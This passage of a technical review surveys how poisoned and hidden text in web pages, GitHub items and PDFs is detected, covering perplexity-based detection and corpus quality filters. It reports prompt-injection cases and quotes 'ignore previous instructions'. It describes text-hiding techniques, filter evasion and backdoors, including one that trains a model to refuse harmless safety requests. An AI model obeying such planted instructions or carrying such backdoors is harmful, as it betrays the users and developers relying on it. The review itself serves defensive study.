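According to its source code, Trafilatura also discards elements that match a list of patterns, and it is stricter than Resiliparse. In the benchmark *WCXB* (2026), it kept 6.6% of the snippets that an extractor should remove, such as pieces of menus, while Resiliparse kept 22.8%. It also found no main text in 1,999 of 2,000 Iocaine pages. Trafilatura therefore probably keeps less hidden text. But both extractors may fail to distinguish a white sentence in the middle of an article from any other sentence, especially if a separate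 file sets the color.

Rendering every page in a browser would remove more hidden text, but it would also add text that scripts load, including the advertisements that Graf and colleagues found missing from crawled text. An attacker could then poison a corpus by buying advertisements, which is not currently possible.

### Hidden text on GitHub

The largest count of hidden text comes from Nakibly and Babo, who wanted to know how often people try to manipulate the AI agents that help run software projects. They scanned README files and 142.7 million issues (bug reports and requests), pull requests (proposed code changes) and comments on GitHub from August 2025 to September 2026. They looked for HTML comments, which GitHub doesn't display but an agent usually receives. They first filtered out the markers that known bots and apps leave in every item they handle.

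| Stage | Items |
|---|---|
| Scanned | 142,716,078 |
| Contained hidden text | 4,902,477 |
| Flagged by a fast language model | 34,448 |
| Kept by a stronger language model | 13,141 |
| Not just text from a project's template | 5,251 |
| Confirmed by hand as aimed at AI | 2,281 |
| Attacks | 43 |

3.4% of the items contained hidden text, and about one in 114,000 of those was an attack. A detector that flagged all hidden text would have had a precision of about 0.0009%.

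The 43 attacks were instructions to agents, not poisoned training data. In 19, the attacker tried to steal passwords or other secrets that the agent could access. In another 16, the attacker tried to make the agent do something for them, such as star the attacker's projects. In the other eight, the attacker tried to forge the agent's decision about an issue or a code change.

Most of the other hidden text consisted of notes to human editors, commented-out text, and markers for software tools. Templates were another large source, because many projects provide a form for new issues with hidden advice on how to fill it in, and GitHub copies this advice into every issue. Of the 13,141 items that both language models had accepted, 7,890 (60%) contained only such text.

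Even the hidden text that really was aimed at AI was mostly harmless:

- In 1,519 items (67%), projects were coordinating their own agents. For example, an agent would leave a hidden note claiming a task so that other agents would skip it.
- In 374 (16%), the text controlled what an AI system wrote, often by telling a project's AI reviewer which language to use.
- In 345 (15%), it restricted agents, for instance by telling them not to edit a section meant for humans.

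Nakibly and Babo also searched one month of GitHub text for 3,721 phrases typical of prompt injection. Of the 123 matches they reviewed, 116 were false positives, mostly coincidences or people discussing such attacks. That is a precision of about 6%, much higher than the precision of concealment alone. They conclude that concealment is a far more selective signal than keywords, but the high selectivity came from the language models and the manual review. The advantage of looking for concealment is that it can find attacks with unexpected wording.

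The language models were not very reliable either. Of the 1,019 items they labeled as attacks before the manual review, only 32 were real attacks. They labeled the other 11 of the 43 real attacks as text that controls an AI system's writing.

Hidden text was slightly more common in README files. Of the two million READMEs from popular projects, 102,355 (5.1%) contained hidden text, mostly in HTML comments (88,983) or through CSS (14,275). Only four projects had an attack, and they shared two attack texts, each found in an original project and a renamed copy. Of 250,000 READMEs from newly created projects, 4.8% had hidden text and none had an attack.

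HTML comments in READMEs matter more for training than those in web pages, because code corpora usually store files unchanged, so the comments probably stay in unless the developer removes them. Hidden text also tends to remain available to crawlers. On November 10, 2026, 34 of the 43 attacks in issues and pull requests were still online with their hidden text intact, the oldest from December 2025.

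### Hidden instructions on the open web

The best figures for ordinary websites come from Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (April 2026). In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, they searched 1.2 billion addresses from the October 2025 Common Crawl for 3,963 phrases associated with prompt injection, such as "ignore previous instructions". After checking the matches, they confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. Injections found through two search engines for internet-connected servers brought the total to 15,387.

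The study counts injections with known wording, whether hidden or not, so it misses injections with other wording and doesn't show how common hidden text is on the web.

Of the 15,387 injections found, about 87% were hidden and only 1.5% were confirmed as visible. About 70% were in places that browsers never display, mainly HTTP headers (information that a server sends along with a page), comments and data for search engines. The other 4,608 were in page elements that a browser could display. When Khodayari and colleagues loaded those pages in a browser in January 2026, 2,703 of these injections were hidden, 236 were visible, and most of the rest had disappeared.

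The hidden page elements used these techniques, often several at once:

| Technique | Injections |
|---|---|
| Low contrast between text and background | 2,397 |
| Covered by another element | 1,860 |
| Outside the visible part of the window | 1,802 |
| Tiny text | 1,358 |
| Element at most one pixel wide or high | 851 |
| `display: none` or `visibility: hidden` | 281 |
| Clipping | 108 |
| Placed behind other layers | 29 |
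| Far off the page | 20 |
| Transparency | 20 |

The true number of hidden injections could be lower because some of these criteria are loose. The study counted text as hidden if its contrast ratio was below 4.5, the usual accessibility minimum for comfortable reading, but many people can read text somewhat below that ratio. It also counted text outside the window, which readers may be able to see by scrolling.

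For training data, where the injections are placed matters more than how many there are. Extractors should drop nearly all of the 70% of injections that browsers never display, since headers are not part of the page and comments and scripts don't count as text. The injections in page elements are the ones that could enter a corpus. Of the 2,703 hidden injections in page elements, only about 10% used `display: none` or `visibility: hidden`, the easiest methods to recognize without rendering. An extractor that looked only for those two would keep most of the rest.

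Khodayari and colleagues also showed that models in use follow hidden instructions more often when extraction removes the signs of hiding. They asked 13 models to summarize pages containing 100 of the injections. The models followed the hidden instruction in 3.9% of trials with plain text, and in 1.1% with either the HTML or a structured snapshot of the rendered page. The comparison with the snapshot is more reliable, because about 20% of the HTML trials failed because the pages were too long for the model.

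The injections again had mixed purposes. Many were meant to make an AI system produce garbage, while others were meant to protect personal data or copyright, or to expose bots. Some were instructions to AI systems not to train on the page. An instruction that the crawler ignores does not prevent training, and it may end up in the corpus with the rest of the page.

### A test on PDFs

Neither count measures a detector's error rates on hidden text. *CrackedPDFs* (Thienpreecha and Subramanian, 2026) provides a benchmark for measuring them, with 29,322 artificial one-page PDFs such as invoices, memos and worksheets. Of these, 9,774 contain instructions hidden by methods such as white text, tiny text, invisible letters and off-page positions. The other 19,548 are harmless, and many are variants of the same documents, used as matched controls.

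The main detector used both the words in a file and features of the file, such as how many pieces of text were white or off the page. On 2,919 test files, it caught 971 of the 973 injected ones (a true-positive rate of 99.8%) and wrongly flagged 78 of the 1,946 harmless ones (a false-positive rate of 4.0%). Its AUROC was 0.998.

The detector's false-positive rate was higher on the matched controls. It classified 95.9% of the injected files and their 973 controls correctly, making about 80 errors, so nearly all of its 78 false positives must have been controls. That means it flagged about 8% of the controls, but it still scored the injected file higher than its control in all 973 pairs.

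Detection was much worse when models used only the file's structure and not its words. Thienpreecha and Subramanian report F1, an average of precision and true-positive rate that is high only if both are high. The combined detector scored 0.960, while two models that used only structure scored 0.651 and 0.502. A third of the test files were injected, so flagging every file would score 0.50, about the same as the weaker model. The benchmark is therefore poor evidence that signs of hiding alone could reveal poisoned text whose wording looks innocent.

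Among detectors that used only the extracted text, PromptGuard, an existing classifier for prompt injection, caught 25% of the injected files. A simple word-frequency model got a perfect score, but it relied partly on marker words that the benchmark's software had added. The combined detector failed on a kind of attack left out of its training, in which the first letters of words or lines spell out the message. It ranked the injected file above its control in only 42% of pairs, slightly worse than chance. Thienpreecha and Subramanian warn that their results may not carry over to real PDFs or to attackers who adapt.

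### Hidden text aimed at training

Some hidden text is meant for training data. *ExpShield* (2024) proposes that website owners add invisible text to their pages to stop models trained on them from exploiting the original writing. It suggests hiding the text with `display: none`, zero-width spaces, or a font size of zero combined with an off-page position. In its tests, a measure of how much models exploited each text fell close to zero for almost all texts. On a real website, the defense would work only if the hidden text survived extraction, and text hidden with `display: none` might not.

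Hiding text this way usually requires control of the page's markup. In the Common Crawl data of Khodayari and colleagues, site operators added 81% of the injections, and users posting comments or similar content added only 1.8%. Graf and colleagues planted comments that were meant to look like ordinary visible ones, so comparing the source with the rendered page would not have revealed them.

An attacker who controls the page may not need to hide anything. Hidden text is most useful on a popular site, where visitors would notice a strange paragraph. On a site that nobody reads, the attacker can leave the poison visible. Poison Fountain's output, for example, is plain text with no markup.

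## How predictable a language model finds the text

Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts each token of a text from the tokens before it. It is high for gibberish but low for fluent text, even when the text is false. Much poison is fluent text written by another language model, so perplexity can miss it.

### The formula

For a text of N tokens, t₁ to t_N, perplexity is

PPL = exp( −(1/N) Σ ln p(tᵢ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁) )

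where p is the probability that the model gives to each token after reading the earlier ones. Suppose a model gives the words of "The train was late" these invented probabilities:

| Token | Probability | −ln p |
|---|---|---|
| The | 0.1 | 2.303 |
| train | 0.01 | 4.605 |
| was | 0.5 | 0.693 |
| late | 0.2 | 1.609 |
| Average | | 2.303 |

The perplexity is exp(2.303), or 10, the same as if the model had to choose among ten equally likely tokens at every step.

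If the last token were "cf", with a probability of one in 100,000, the perplexity would be 119. In a 1,000-token document with a perplexity of 10, the same replacement would raise the perplexity only to 10.1, ignoring any effect on the words that follow. A short trigger therefore has little effect on the perplexity of a long document, as with the other document-wide averages.

Some papers omit the exponential and report the average itself, called log-perplexity. This doesn't change the order of the documents, so the AUROC stays the same.

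### Comparison with entropy and with model outputs

Perplexity depends on word order and on the scoring model, while character entropy depends only on how often each character occurs in the document. Most of the studies below use GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019. GPT-2 usually splits a Hindi character into two or more pieces, and the later pieces are easy to predict from the earlier ones. Its perplexity on a Hindi sentence is therefore not comparable with that of a model whose vocabulary contains whole Hindi words, so a developer has to set a new threshold for each scoring model.

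Perplexity also takes far more computation than counting characters, since a model has to process every token of every document.

Souly and colleagues used perplexity to judge a trained model's output, not to score documents. Output entropy measures how evenly a model spreads probability over the possible next tokens. A backdoored model that always gives the same reply after a trigger would have low output entropy at that point. Neither measure of a model's output can screen documents before training.

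### Random tokens

Random tokens should have a very high perplexity. If tokens are drawn uniformly from a vocabulary of V tokens, the best a model can do is give each one a probability of 1/V, so the expected log-perplexity (the average of −ln p) is at least ln V. For GPT-2, which has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, this minimum is about 10.8.

A document built like those of Souly and colleagues, with 125 tokens of prose at a perplexity of 20 followed by 650 random tokens, should have an overall perplexity of about 14,000 or more. The value would be lower if the gibberish came from a different tokenizer, but probably still far above that of any normal prose.

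The closest measurement comes from retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program finds documents related to a user's question and gives them to an already trained model. Retrieval poisoning plants documents in the collection the program searches. It doesn't alter the model, but the question is still whether planted text looks different from clean text.

*MIRAGE* (2025) used Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to measure the perplexity of several kinds of planted documents. Documents from GCG, which searches for effective token strings without trying to make them readable, had a median log-perplexity near 5 (a perplexity of roughly 150). The paper's own attack produced fluent documents with a median of about 1 (a perplexity below 3). Their log-perplexity distribution was indistinguishable from that of clean documents, so a simple threshold would miss them, although it would catch the GCG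 documents.

### Rare words and ONION

Early text backdoors often used a rare, meaningless word as the trigger. Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *ONION*, designed a defense that finds such words by deleting them one at a time. Their example is the sentence "I really love cf this 3D movie." The suspicion score of word i is

fᵢ = p₀ − pᵢ

where p₀ is the perplexity of the full sentence and pᵢ is its perplexity without that word. If the full sentence had a perplexity of 300 and deleting "cf" reduced it to 80, the score of "cf" would be 220. ONION deletes every word whose score exceeds a threshold. This avoids much of the dilution problem, because the score belongs to a single word.

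ONION mainly cleans the inputs to a trained model, though Qi and colleagues also describe a version for training data. They tested ONION on text classifiers with five kinds of backdoor. On average, it reduced the attack success rate by 56 percentage points and accuracy on clean inputs by about one point.

ONION was much less accurate at picking out individual words. In a test on film reviews with rare-word triggers, it removed 76% of the trigger words, but only 56% of the words it removed from poisoned reviews were triggers. In one review it deleted both the trigger "mn" and the harmless word "screen". Most of the harmless words it deleted were rare. This would be a bigger problem in a pretraining corpus, which is full of names, product codes and technical terms.

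ONION also depends on the trigger being out of place. On the same film reviews, with the language model BERT as the classifier, it cut the success rate of a backdoor triggered by rare words from 100% to 38%, but only to 76% when the trigger was a whole sentence. *RAP* (2021) likewise reports that ONION worked fairly well against rare words but failed against a natural sentence, because inserting such a sentence hardly changes the perplexity.

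Checking every word is also slow. A 1,000-word document needs 1,001 perplexity calculations, which is feasible for a small fine-tuning set but not for a web corpus.

### Scoring parts of a document

Scoring a few tokens at a time limits dilution with less computation. *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs* (2025) tested this on training data. The attack hides payloads in training examples so that the payloads spread to other models through machine-generated text. The detector averaged perplexity over a short sliding window and flagged an example if any window's average exceeded a threshold. When the payloads were at random positions, it classified 86.8% of examples correctly, with a false-positive rate of about 10%. If half of the examples were poisoned, that implies a true-positive rate of about 84%. The detector caught far fewer payloads when the attacker surrounded them with text that made them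 fit in better.

Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks*, divide each document into just two chunks. Their system, RAGuard, compares a retrieved document with 1,000 documents sampled from the same collection. It flags the document in either of these cases:

- The difference in log-perplexity between the two chunks is among the top or bottom 2.5% of the sample.
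- The higher of the two log-perplexities is among the top 2.5%.

RAGuard also flags text that is unusually similar to the user's question. That test has no equivalent for training data, because there is no question to compare the text with.

The researchers tested RAGuard on planted passages from *PoisonedRAG* (2024). That attack had made a model give the attacker's answer to up to 97% of target questions by planting five passages per question among 2.7 million clean texts. The table shows the results for perplexity alone, without the similarity test:

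| Dataset | Whole text: poison flagged | Whole text: clean flagged | Two chunks: poison flagged | Two chunks: clean flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 59.3% | 69.7% | 89.3% | 4.3% |
| MS MARCO | 58.4% | 39.6% | 65.0% | 2.5% |
| HotpotQA | 41.3% | 70.4% | 70.5% | 4.6% |

Whole-text perplexity was useless for detecting the poison. On two of the three datasets, it flagged a larger share of the clean texts than of the poisoned ones. Scoring two chunks of each text worked much better, catching 65% to 89% of the poisoned texts while flagging fewer than 5% of the clean ones.

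The result for two chunks may not hold for other kinds of poison. Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, point out that PoisonedRAG's code puts the target question at the start of every planted passage. When they deleted only the question, the AUROC of their version of RAGuard fell from 0.953 to 0.758, and the share of poison it missed rose from 19% to 76%. Their version included the similarity test, so it isn't clear how much of the loss came from perplexity. But the change from question to answer could make two chunks score differently, and most poisoned training documents would not start with a question.

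### Thresholds based on clean text

Most of these tests use a percentile of the scores of clean text as the threshold. A developer who flags every document that scores above the 95th percentile of a clean sample will wrongly flag about 5% of clean documents, provided the sample resembles the corpus.

Layek, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *BhashaGuard*, applied this rule to training data for Hindi text classifiers. They tried to poison 10% of the examples by inserting an uncommon Hindi word or adding a natural sentence, such as the Hindi for "I bought last week", and changing the label. They then removed every training example above the 95th percentile and trained the classifier again. The table gives the average attack success rate over three classifiers and three datasets:

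| Trigger | No filter | Filter with GPT-2 | Filter with Gemma-2B | Filter with LLaMA-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncommon word | 53.1% | 31.4% | 22.8% | 31.2% |
| Added sentence | 62.3% | 41.6% | 36.5% | 26.3% |

The filter helped with all three scoring models but did not stop either attack. Gemma-2B worked best when the triggers were uncommon words, and LLaMA-2 worked best when they were sentences.

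Layek and colleagues report only attack success, not how many poisoned examples the filter caught. The improvement is also surprisingly large. The attack accepted a poisoned example only if its perplexity rose by no more than 2.5, and the average rise was about 0.6 for words and 1.2 for sentences. Such small changes should push few examples over the 95th percentile unless the clean scores were very close together. Since the experiments used a single random seed, part of the improvement may be due to chance.

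Kumar and Sahaym found that the success of a GPT-2 threshold set at the 99th percentile of clean passages depended heavily on the text. It missed all of PoisonedRAG's original passages for Natural Questions, with or without the question at the start. They then used PoisonedRAG's template to generate new poison for a medical collection. There, the same kind of threshold missed only 6.2%, and the AUROC was 0.993. They attribute the difference to the collections and to the models that wrote the poison.

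### When poison is more predictable than clean text

The strongest evidence against perplexity as a detector of poisoned training data comes from Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*. In their attack, BenchDoor, someone offers developers fine-tuning data that raises a model's score on a public benchmark and also plants a backdoor. They tested three tasks:

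- **MMLU** consists of multiple-choice questions. The trigger is a change in the option labels, from "A." to "(A)", and the model learns to choose the first option.
- **TweetEval** asks for the sentiment of tweets. The model learns to label any text about AI as negative.
- **FalseReject** consists of harmless requests on sensitive topics. The model learns to refuse requests about preventing self-harm or about drug safety.

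The attack worked on at least 82% of test inputs with the trigger. Wu and colleagues then used GPT-2 to score the poisoned inputs and an equal number of clean ones. They treated high perplexity as suspicious and allowed a false-positive rate of at most 5%. The last column of the table shows the results of treating low perplexity as suspicious instead.

| Dataset | Median, clean | Median, poisoned | AUROC | True-positive rate | AUROC if reversed |
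|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 24.65 | 20.70 | 0.414 | 2.8% | 0.586 |
| TweetEval | 233.11 | 59.01 | 0.098 | 0% | 0.902 |
| FalseReject | 92.39 | 34.76 | 0.084 | 0% | 0.916 |

Filtering out high-perplexity examples would have raised the share of poison in this dataset, because it would have removed some clean examples and almost none of the poison.

The likely reason is that machine-written text is easier to predict than human text. A language model writes by choosing tokens it rates as probable, and other models trained on similar text tend to rate the same tokens as probable. People use slang, misspell words and change the subject, which makes their text harder to predict. In the TweetEval test, the poison was generated text about AI and the clean examples were real tweets, so the low AUROC mostly reflects the difference between machine and human writing. In the MMLU test, the poison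 came from the same pool of questions as the clean data, and the AUROC was much closer to chance.

A retrieval study found the same reversal in a weaker form. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, studied AI systems that search the web and write reports. They took 300 snippets from pages such as Reddit threads, appended text that promoted a made-up product or business, and compared them with 300 clean snippets of the same length. They used three scores:

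- **GPT-2 perplexity**, which they appear to report as a logarithm.
- **Log-rank**, which looks up each token's position in the model's list of candidates, from most to least likely, and averages the logarithms of these positions.
- **Binoculars**, a detector of machine-written text that compares the predictions of two models.

| Score | Clean snippets | Poisoned snippets | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
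| GPT-2 perplexity | 3.51 ± 0.45 | 3.29 ± 0.28 | 0.675 |
| Log-rank | 1.88 ± 0.31 | 1.78 ± 0.19 | 0.615 |
| Binoculars | 1.17 ± 0.06 | 1.14 ± 0.05 | 0.650 |

Poisoned snippets averaged lower than clean ones on all three scores. The AUROCs are above 0.5, so they must have been calculated with low scores counted as suspicious, the opposite of the convention in the BenchDoor study. If high perplexity were the warning sign instead, the first AUROC would be 0.325. The gap between poisoned and clean snippets is smaller than for TweetEval, probably because most of each poisoned snippet was still genuine user text.

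Results for PoisonedRAG's passages conflict. *TriShieldRAG* (Mohanty, Patel and colleagues, 2026) quotes the original study's AUROCs, 0.25 on Natural Questions and 0.12 on MS MARCO, and attributes them to the fluency of machine-written poison. Kumar and Sahaym report 0.773 for the Natural Questions passages. The two Natural Questions results would nearly agree if Kumar and Sahaym's figure ignored whether poison scored higher or lower than clean text, since 1 − 0.773 is 0.227. That would also explain why a threshold for high perplexity missed every passage. Otherwise, the two tests probably used different clean texts or scoring models.

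Sometimes poisoned and clean text are about equally predictable. *Thought-Transfer* (2026) poisoned training examples of a model's step-by-step reasoning, then compared 100 poisoned examples about organic chemistry with 100 clean ones on subjects such as physics and crosswords. A predictability threshold that removed 15% of the poisoned examples also removed 18% of the clean ones. A plausible explanation is that a language model had written the clean reasoning too.

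### Flagging low perplexity instead

Wu and colleagues suggest that filtering in the opposite direction might help, but the high reversed AUROCs, 0.902 and 0.916, come from comparisons in which low perplexity may mostly reflect how the text was written, who wrote it, or its topic. On MMLU, where the two sets had the same source, the reversed AUROC was only 0.586.

Suppose the ± figures that Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov report for their snippets are standard deviations, and that the scores are roughly normally distributed. A threshold that flags the 5% of clean snippets with the lowest log-perplexity would then be 2.77, and it would flag only about 3% of the poisoned snippets, despite the detector's AUROC of 0.675. Clean snippets would be more common at both extremes because their scores vary more. Flagging the highest scores instead would do even worse.

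A web corpus also contains much harmless text with low perplexity. Software licenses, cookie notices, product listings, well-known quotations and most text from language models are all easy to predict. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov cite a 2024 estimate that roughly 5% of English Wikipedia articles contain AI-generated text, and the share on the open web is probably higher by now. If 5% of a billion-document corpus were machine-written, even a perfect detector of machine-written text would flag 50 million documents, or about 200,000 harmless documents for each document in a 250-document attack. Deleting them all would also remove any useful machine-written text, which developers often include in fine-tuning data on purpose.

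Attackers can also adjust the perplexity of their text. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026), a retrieval study, found that a very simple change to a planted document can greatly lower its perplexity without altering its meaning. An attacker who wants higher perplexity can write the poison by hand.

Low loss may be a more useful sign of poisoning when it is measured on a model that has already trained on the poison. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned a model on their poisoned data for two passes, then measured its loss on each example's answer, meaning the average of −ln p over the answer's tokens. With high loss as the warning sign, the AUROC was 0.029 on MMLU and 0.000 on TweetEval and FalseReject. With low loss as the warning sign, it would be 0.971 on MMLU and 1.000 on the other two, where practically every poisoned answer had a lower loss than every clean one.

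A likely explanation is that the poisoned answers followed a very simple rule, such as "always refuse", which the model learned quickly. But clean examples can follow simple rules too, and a real fine-tuning set might contain many, such as correct refusals of harmful requests. The method also requires a developer to train a model on the suspect data, remove the examples with the lowest loss and train again from the original model, which is practical for fine-tuning but hardly for pretraining.

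## Corpus quality filters tested on poisoned text and code

The quality filters in developers' curation pipelines already compute many of these features for every document. *Anti-AI in the Wild* is the most thorough test of whether such filters also remove poison. The researchers ran poisoned and ordinary documents through copies of four public pipelines and compared their survival rates, the share of each set that a pipeline keeps. A pipeline can separate the two sets only if their survival rates differ.

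### Four public pipelines

FineWeb, C4 and DCLM-baseline process web text, and StarCoder2 processes source code.

| Pipeline | Main steps |
|---|---|
| FineWeb | extract text with Trafilatura and drop blocklisted addresses; keep English; apply the Gopher quality and repetition rules; remove near-duplicates; apply most C4 rules; apply three further rules about lines |
| C4 | take the text of the full page; keep English; apply rules about lines and sentences; drop pages with obscene words; remove repeated passages |
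| DCLM-baseline | extract text with Resiliparse; apply rules from an earlier corpus, RefinedWeb, including a language check and Gopher rules; remove near-duplicates; keep the pages that a learned classifier scores highest |
| StarCoder2 | remove near-duplicates; drop autogenerated files, files with few letters and files with very long lines; drop web pages with little visible text |

The order of the rules mainly affects which one counts as removing a page, since a page that breaks any rule is removed regardless. For FineWeb, the table uses the developers' order, while *Anti-AI in the Wild* lists near-duplicate removal last.

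Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) developed the three further rules in *The FineWeb Datasets* by comparing more than 50 statistics between a better and a worse set of web pages. They looked for values that were more common in the worse set, and kept the three rules that most improved models trained on the filtered text. These remove a page if at most 12% of its lines end in punctuation, if repeated lines contain at least 10% of its characters, or if at least 67% of its lines are shorter than 30 characters. FineWeb's developers were looking only for low quality, but a developer could look for signs of poison in the same way, by comparing a poisoned set with a clean one.

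The C4 rules come from *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019). They keep a line only if it has at least three words and ends with a period, a question mark, an exclamation mark or a closing quotation mark. They drop a page if it has fewer than five sentences or contains a curly bracket, which is common in code and rare in prose.

DCLM-baseline relies most on its quality classifier, a small model trained to distinguish good pages from average ones. According to *DataComp-LM* (2024), the good examples were instruction-answer pairs from a chatbot training set and popular posts from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". The average examples were random web pages. The pipeline keeps the highest-scoring 10% of pages.

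*StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) describes filters that limit a file's average line length to 100 characters and its longest line to 1,000, with exceptions for some formats, and require at least 25% of the file to be letters. The pipeline also searches for base64 and similar encodings. It drops a file if one encoded string is longer than 1,024 characters or if encoded text makes up more than half of the file, so a 300-character payload in a normal file would pass.

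The original StarCoder2 project also ran a malware scanner, which removed 59,442 of 654 million files, or 0.009%. This is the only step in the four pipelines that checks for malicious content. It detects known malware, so it would probably miss code that is merely wrong.

### The tools and the comparison sets

The poisoned documents came from three tools that people use against AI crawlers. One of them, Poison Fountain, is a web service that returns new, deliberately faulty text or code for every request, and website owners can forward a crawler's requests to it. The researchers collected 2,000 responses in August 2026 and kept 968 text responses and 1,003 code responses, leaving out 29 that were mixed or unreadable.

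Nepenthes and Iocaine are tarpits, tools that feed generated pages to crawlers. They are meant mainly to waste the crawler's time, not to change a model, so their output is data poisoning only in a loose sense. The researchers made 2,000 pages with Iocaine and 4,000 with Nepenthes' text generator, which was trained on old books for half of its pages and on web text for the other half.

For comparison, the researchers took 2,000 documents each from FineWeb and The Stack. Documents in these finished corpora have already passed similar filters, so they pass more often than ordinary documents do. The researchers therefore added 1,904 unfiltered pages from Common Crawl and 2,000 unfiltered files from 104 GitHub repositories. Most of Poison Fountain's texts read like documentation, so they also collected 2,000 pages of genuine technical documentation of similar lengths.

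### Poisoned code

Three of the researchers checked a random sample of Poison Fountain's output by hand for nonexistent functions, misuse of real functions, false facts and broken logic. They found at least one defect in 109 of 164 code files (66.5%) and in 110 of 158 texts (69.6%). One program writes an empty value whenever there is data to save, and a sports report mentions a nonexistent baseball team, the Fort Worth Astros. The three agreed closely on which documents were defective. However, they checked only Poison Fountain's output, and ordinary code has bugs too, so some of the defects may not be deliberate.

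StarCoder2's filters kept 93.6% of the Poison Fountain code, compared with 95.0% of the unfiltered GitHub files and 95.3% of the files from The Stack. Used to detect poison, the filters would have a true-positive rate of 6.4% and a false-positive rate of 5.0% on the GitHub files, a difference that could be due to chance. Filtering left the defect rate almost unchanged, with defects in 65.2% of the audited files that passed.

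This is unsurprising, since a wrong condition or a misused function doesn't change line lengths or the share of letters. Simple checks of the code itself didn't help either. The Poison Fountain code had valid syntax in 99.7% of cases, and only 3.0% of it had imports that the checker couldn't resolve, compared with 10.0% of The Stack. A filter on unresolved imports would therefore remove a larger share of the clean code than of the poison.

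Two other ideas also failed. The researchers listed the names used in half of The Stack and treated any name not on the list as invented, which wrongly flagged 61.5% of the genuine names in the other half. They also considered searching the web for known defects, but every defect they had confirmed occurred only once in the 2,000 responses.

Language models were better at finding defects but were still unreliable. The researchers gave six models the same instructions as the human checkers and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The models scored between 0.16 and 0.57. They missed broken logic and misused functions more often than the humans did, probably because finding these errors requires understanding the whole document. Much stronger models are now available and might do better.

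The StarCoder2 result assumes that someone uploads the poisoned code to public repositories, as Slopinator does, because the pipeline takes files from repositories, not web pages. Newer pipelines might remove more of the poisoned code. *UltraData-Code* (2026) describes one that uses learned models to judge a file's role and quality, but it doesn't seem to have been tested on poisoned code.

### Poisoned text

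The results for text varied much more. The table shows the percentage of each set that survived.

| Set | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM-baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain text | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Nepenthes, trained on books | 5.6% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Nepenthes, trained on web text | 6.7% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Iocaine | 0.0% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| Unfiltered Common Crawl | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Genuine technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |
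| Pages already in FineWeb | 84.8% | 79.6% | 1.2% |

FineWeb's filters kept a smaller share of Poison Fountain's text than of real English pages, while C4's kept about the same share of both. Of the crawled pages that passed the language check, FineWeb kept 33.2% and C4 kept 46.8%. Both kept a larger share of the poison than of the whole unfiltered crawl, but that comparison is misleading because only 28.1% of the crawled pages are in English.

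The results on genuine documentation show that FineWeb is not even a moderately good poison detector. The Gopher rule that requires most words to contain a letter accounted for 97.2% of the removals of Poison Fountain text, but the same rule removed a larger share of the genuine documentation than of the poisoned text. A likely reason is that documentation is full of version numbers, operators and table borders, which count as words without letters.

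The FineWeb filter removed 98.4% of the Poison Fountain texts that read like documentation and 99.7% of the genuine documentation. The high removal rate for the poison therefore reflects its genre, and the filter is slightly worse than chance at distinguishing the poison from real documents of the same kind.

Poison Fountain text that doesn't read like documentation probably passes FineWeb's filters much more often than text that does. In a sample of 50 texts, 41 read like documentation and 7 like news. If that sample is representative, about 65% of the texts that didn't read like documentation must have passed for the overall rate to be 13.0%. This estimate is rough because the sample is small, but it suggests that FineWeb's filters would do little to remove false news reports.

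DCLM-baseline kept only one of the 968 Poison Fountain texts (0.1%), but this is also weak evidence that it can detect poison, because the pipeline removed almost all of the other text too. It kept only 0.2% of the unfiltered crawl and 1.2% of the pages from FineWeb.

A perplexity filter would not have caught Poison Fountain's text either. The text's median perplexity was 31, compared with 42 for FineWeb pages, so removing unpredictable text would discard more real pages than poison.

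### Tarpit pages

Iocaine's pages are easy to filter out because they contain no article. Of these pages, 36.3% passed the Gopher quality rules, compared with 98.3% of real web text.

Almost all Nepenthes pages passed the same rules because the generator copies the word frequencies of real prose. FineWeb removed most of them with its own rules about lines, C4 with its rule about final punctuation, and DCLM-baseline with its classifier.

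Perplexity worked much better on Nepenthes. After the researchers removed the HTML, only about 1% of the pages passed their perplexity filter. With the HTML left in, 68.1% of pages from the book-trained generator passed, because HTML tags are very easy to predict. None of the four pipelines uses a perplexity filter. The developers of DCLM-baseline tried one that kept the most predictable pages, but *DataComp-LM* reports that their classifier produced better models.

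Some tarpit output has already reached FineWeb, a released corpus. Between January and June 2026, Common Crawl stored 564 distinct documents from three sites that people had named on Reddit: 495 from Nepenthes, 55 from a blogger's homemade tarpit and 14 from Poison Fountain. The tools' developers ran all three sites. FineWeb's latest crawl is older than these captures, so the researchers searched two of its 2025 crawls, in which Common Crawl had stored 36 Nepenthes pages. They found one of those pages in FineWeb. That rate of 2.8% is very close to the 3.0% of archived Nepenthes pages that passed the researchers' copy of the FineWeb pipeline, which is good evidence that the copy behaves like the original.

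### Page format

FineWeb's filters kept 69.1% of the homemade tarpit's archived pages and C4's kept 63.6%, far higher shares than for Nepenthes. Both tarpits serve text from Markov generators, so the researchers suspected that page format explained the difference. They rebuilt the homemade tarpit's format, filled it with text from their own generator, and changed one property at a time, such as punctuation, paragraph length or number of links.

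FineWeb's filters kept between 0% and 91.9% of the rebuilt pages, depending on the version, although the text was always nonsense. Some changes that eliminated nearly every page under FineWeb made no difference under C4, and changing the number of links did the reverse. A survival rate for one tarpit therefore doesn't apply to another with a different layout, even if their text is equally meaningless.

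C4 rejected about half of the rebuilt pages for an unrelated reason. Its list of obscene words removed pages about sexual selection, a topic the generator had picked up from 19th-century scientific prose. The rule would presumably remove genuine biology pages too.

### Learned quality classifiers

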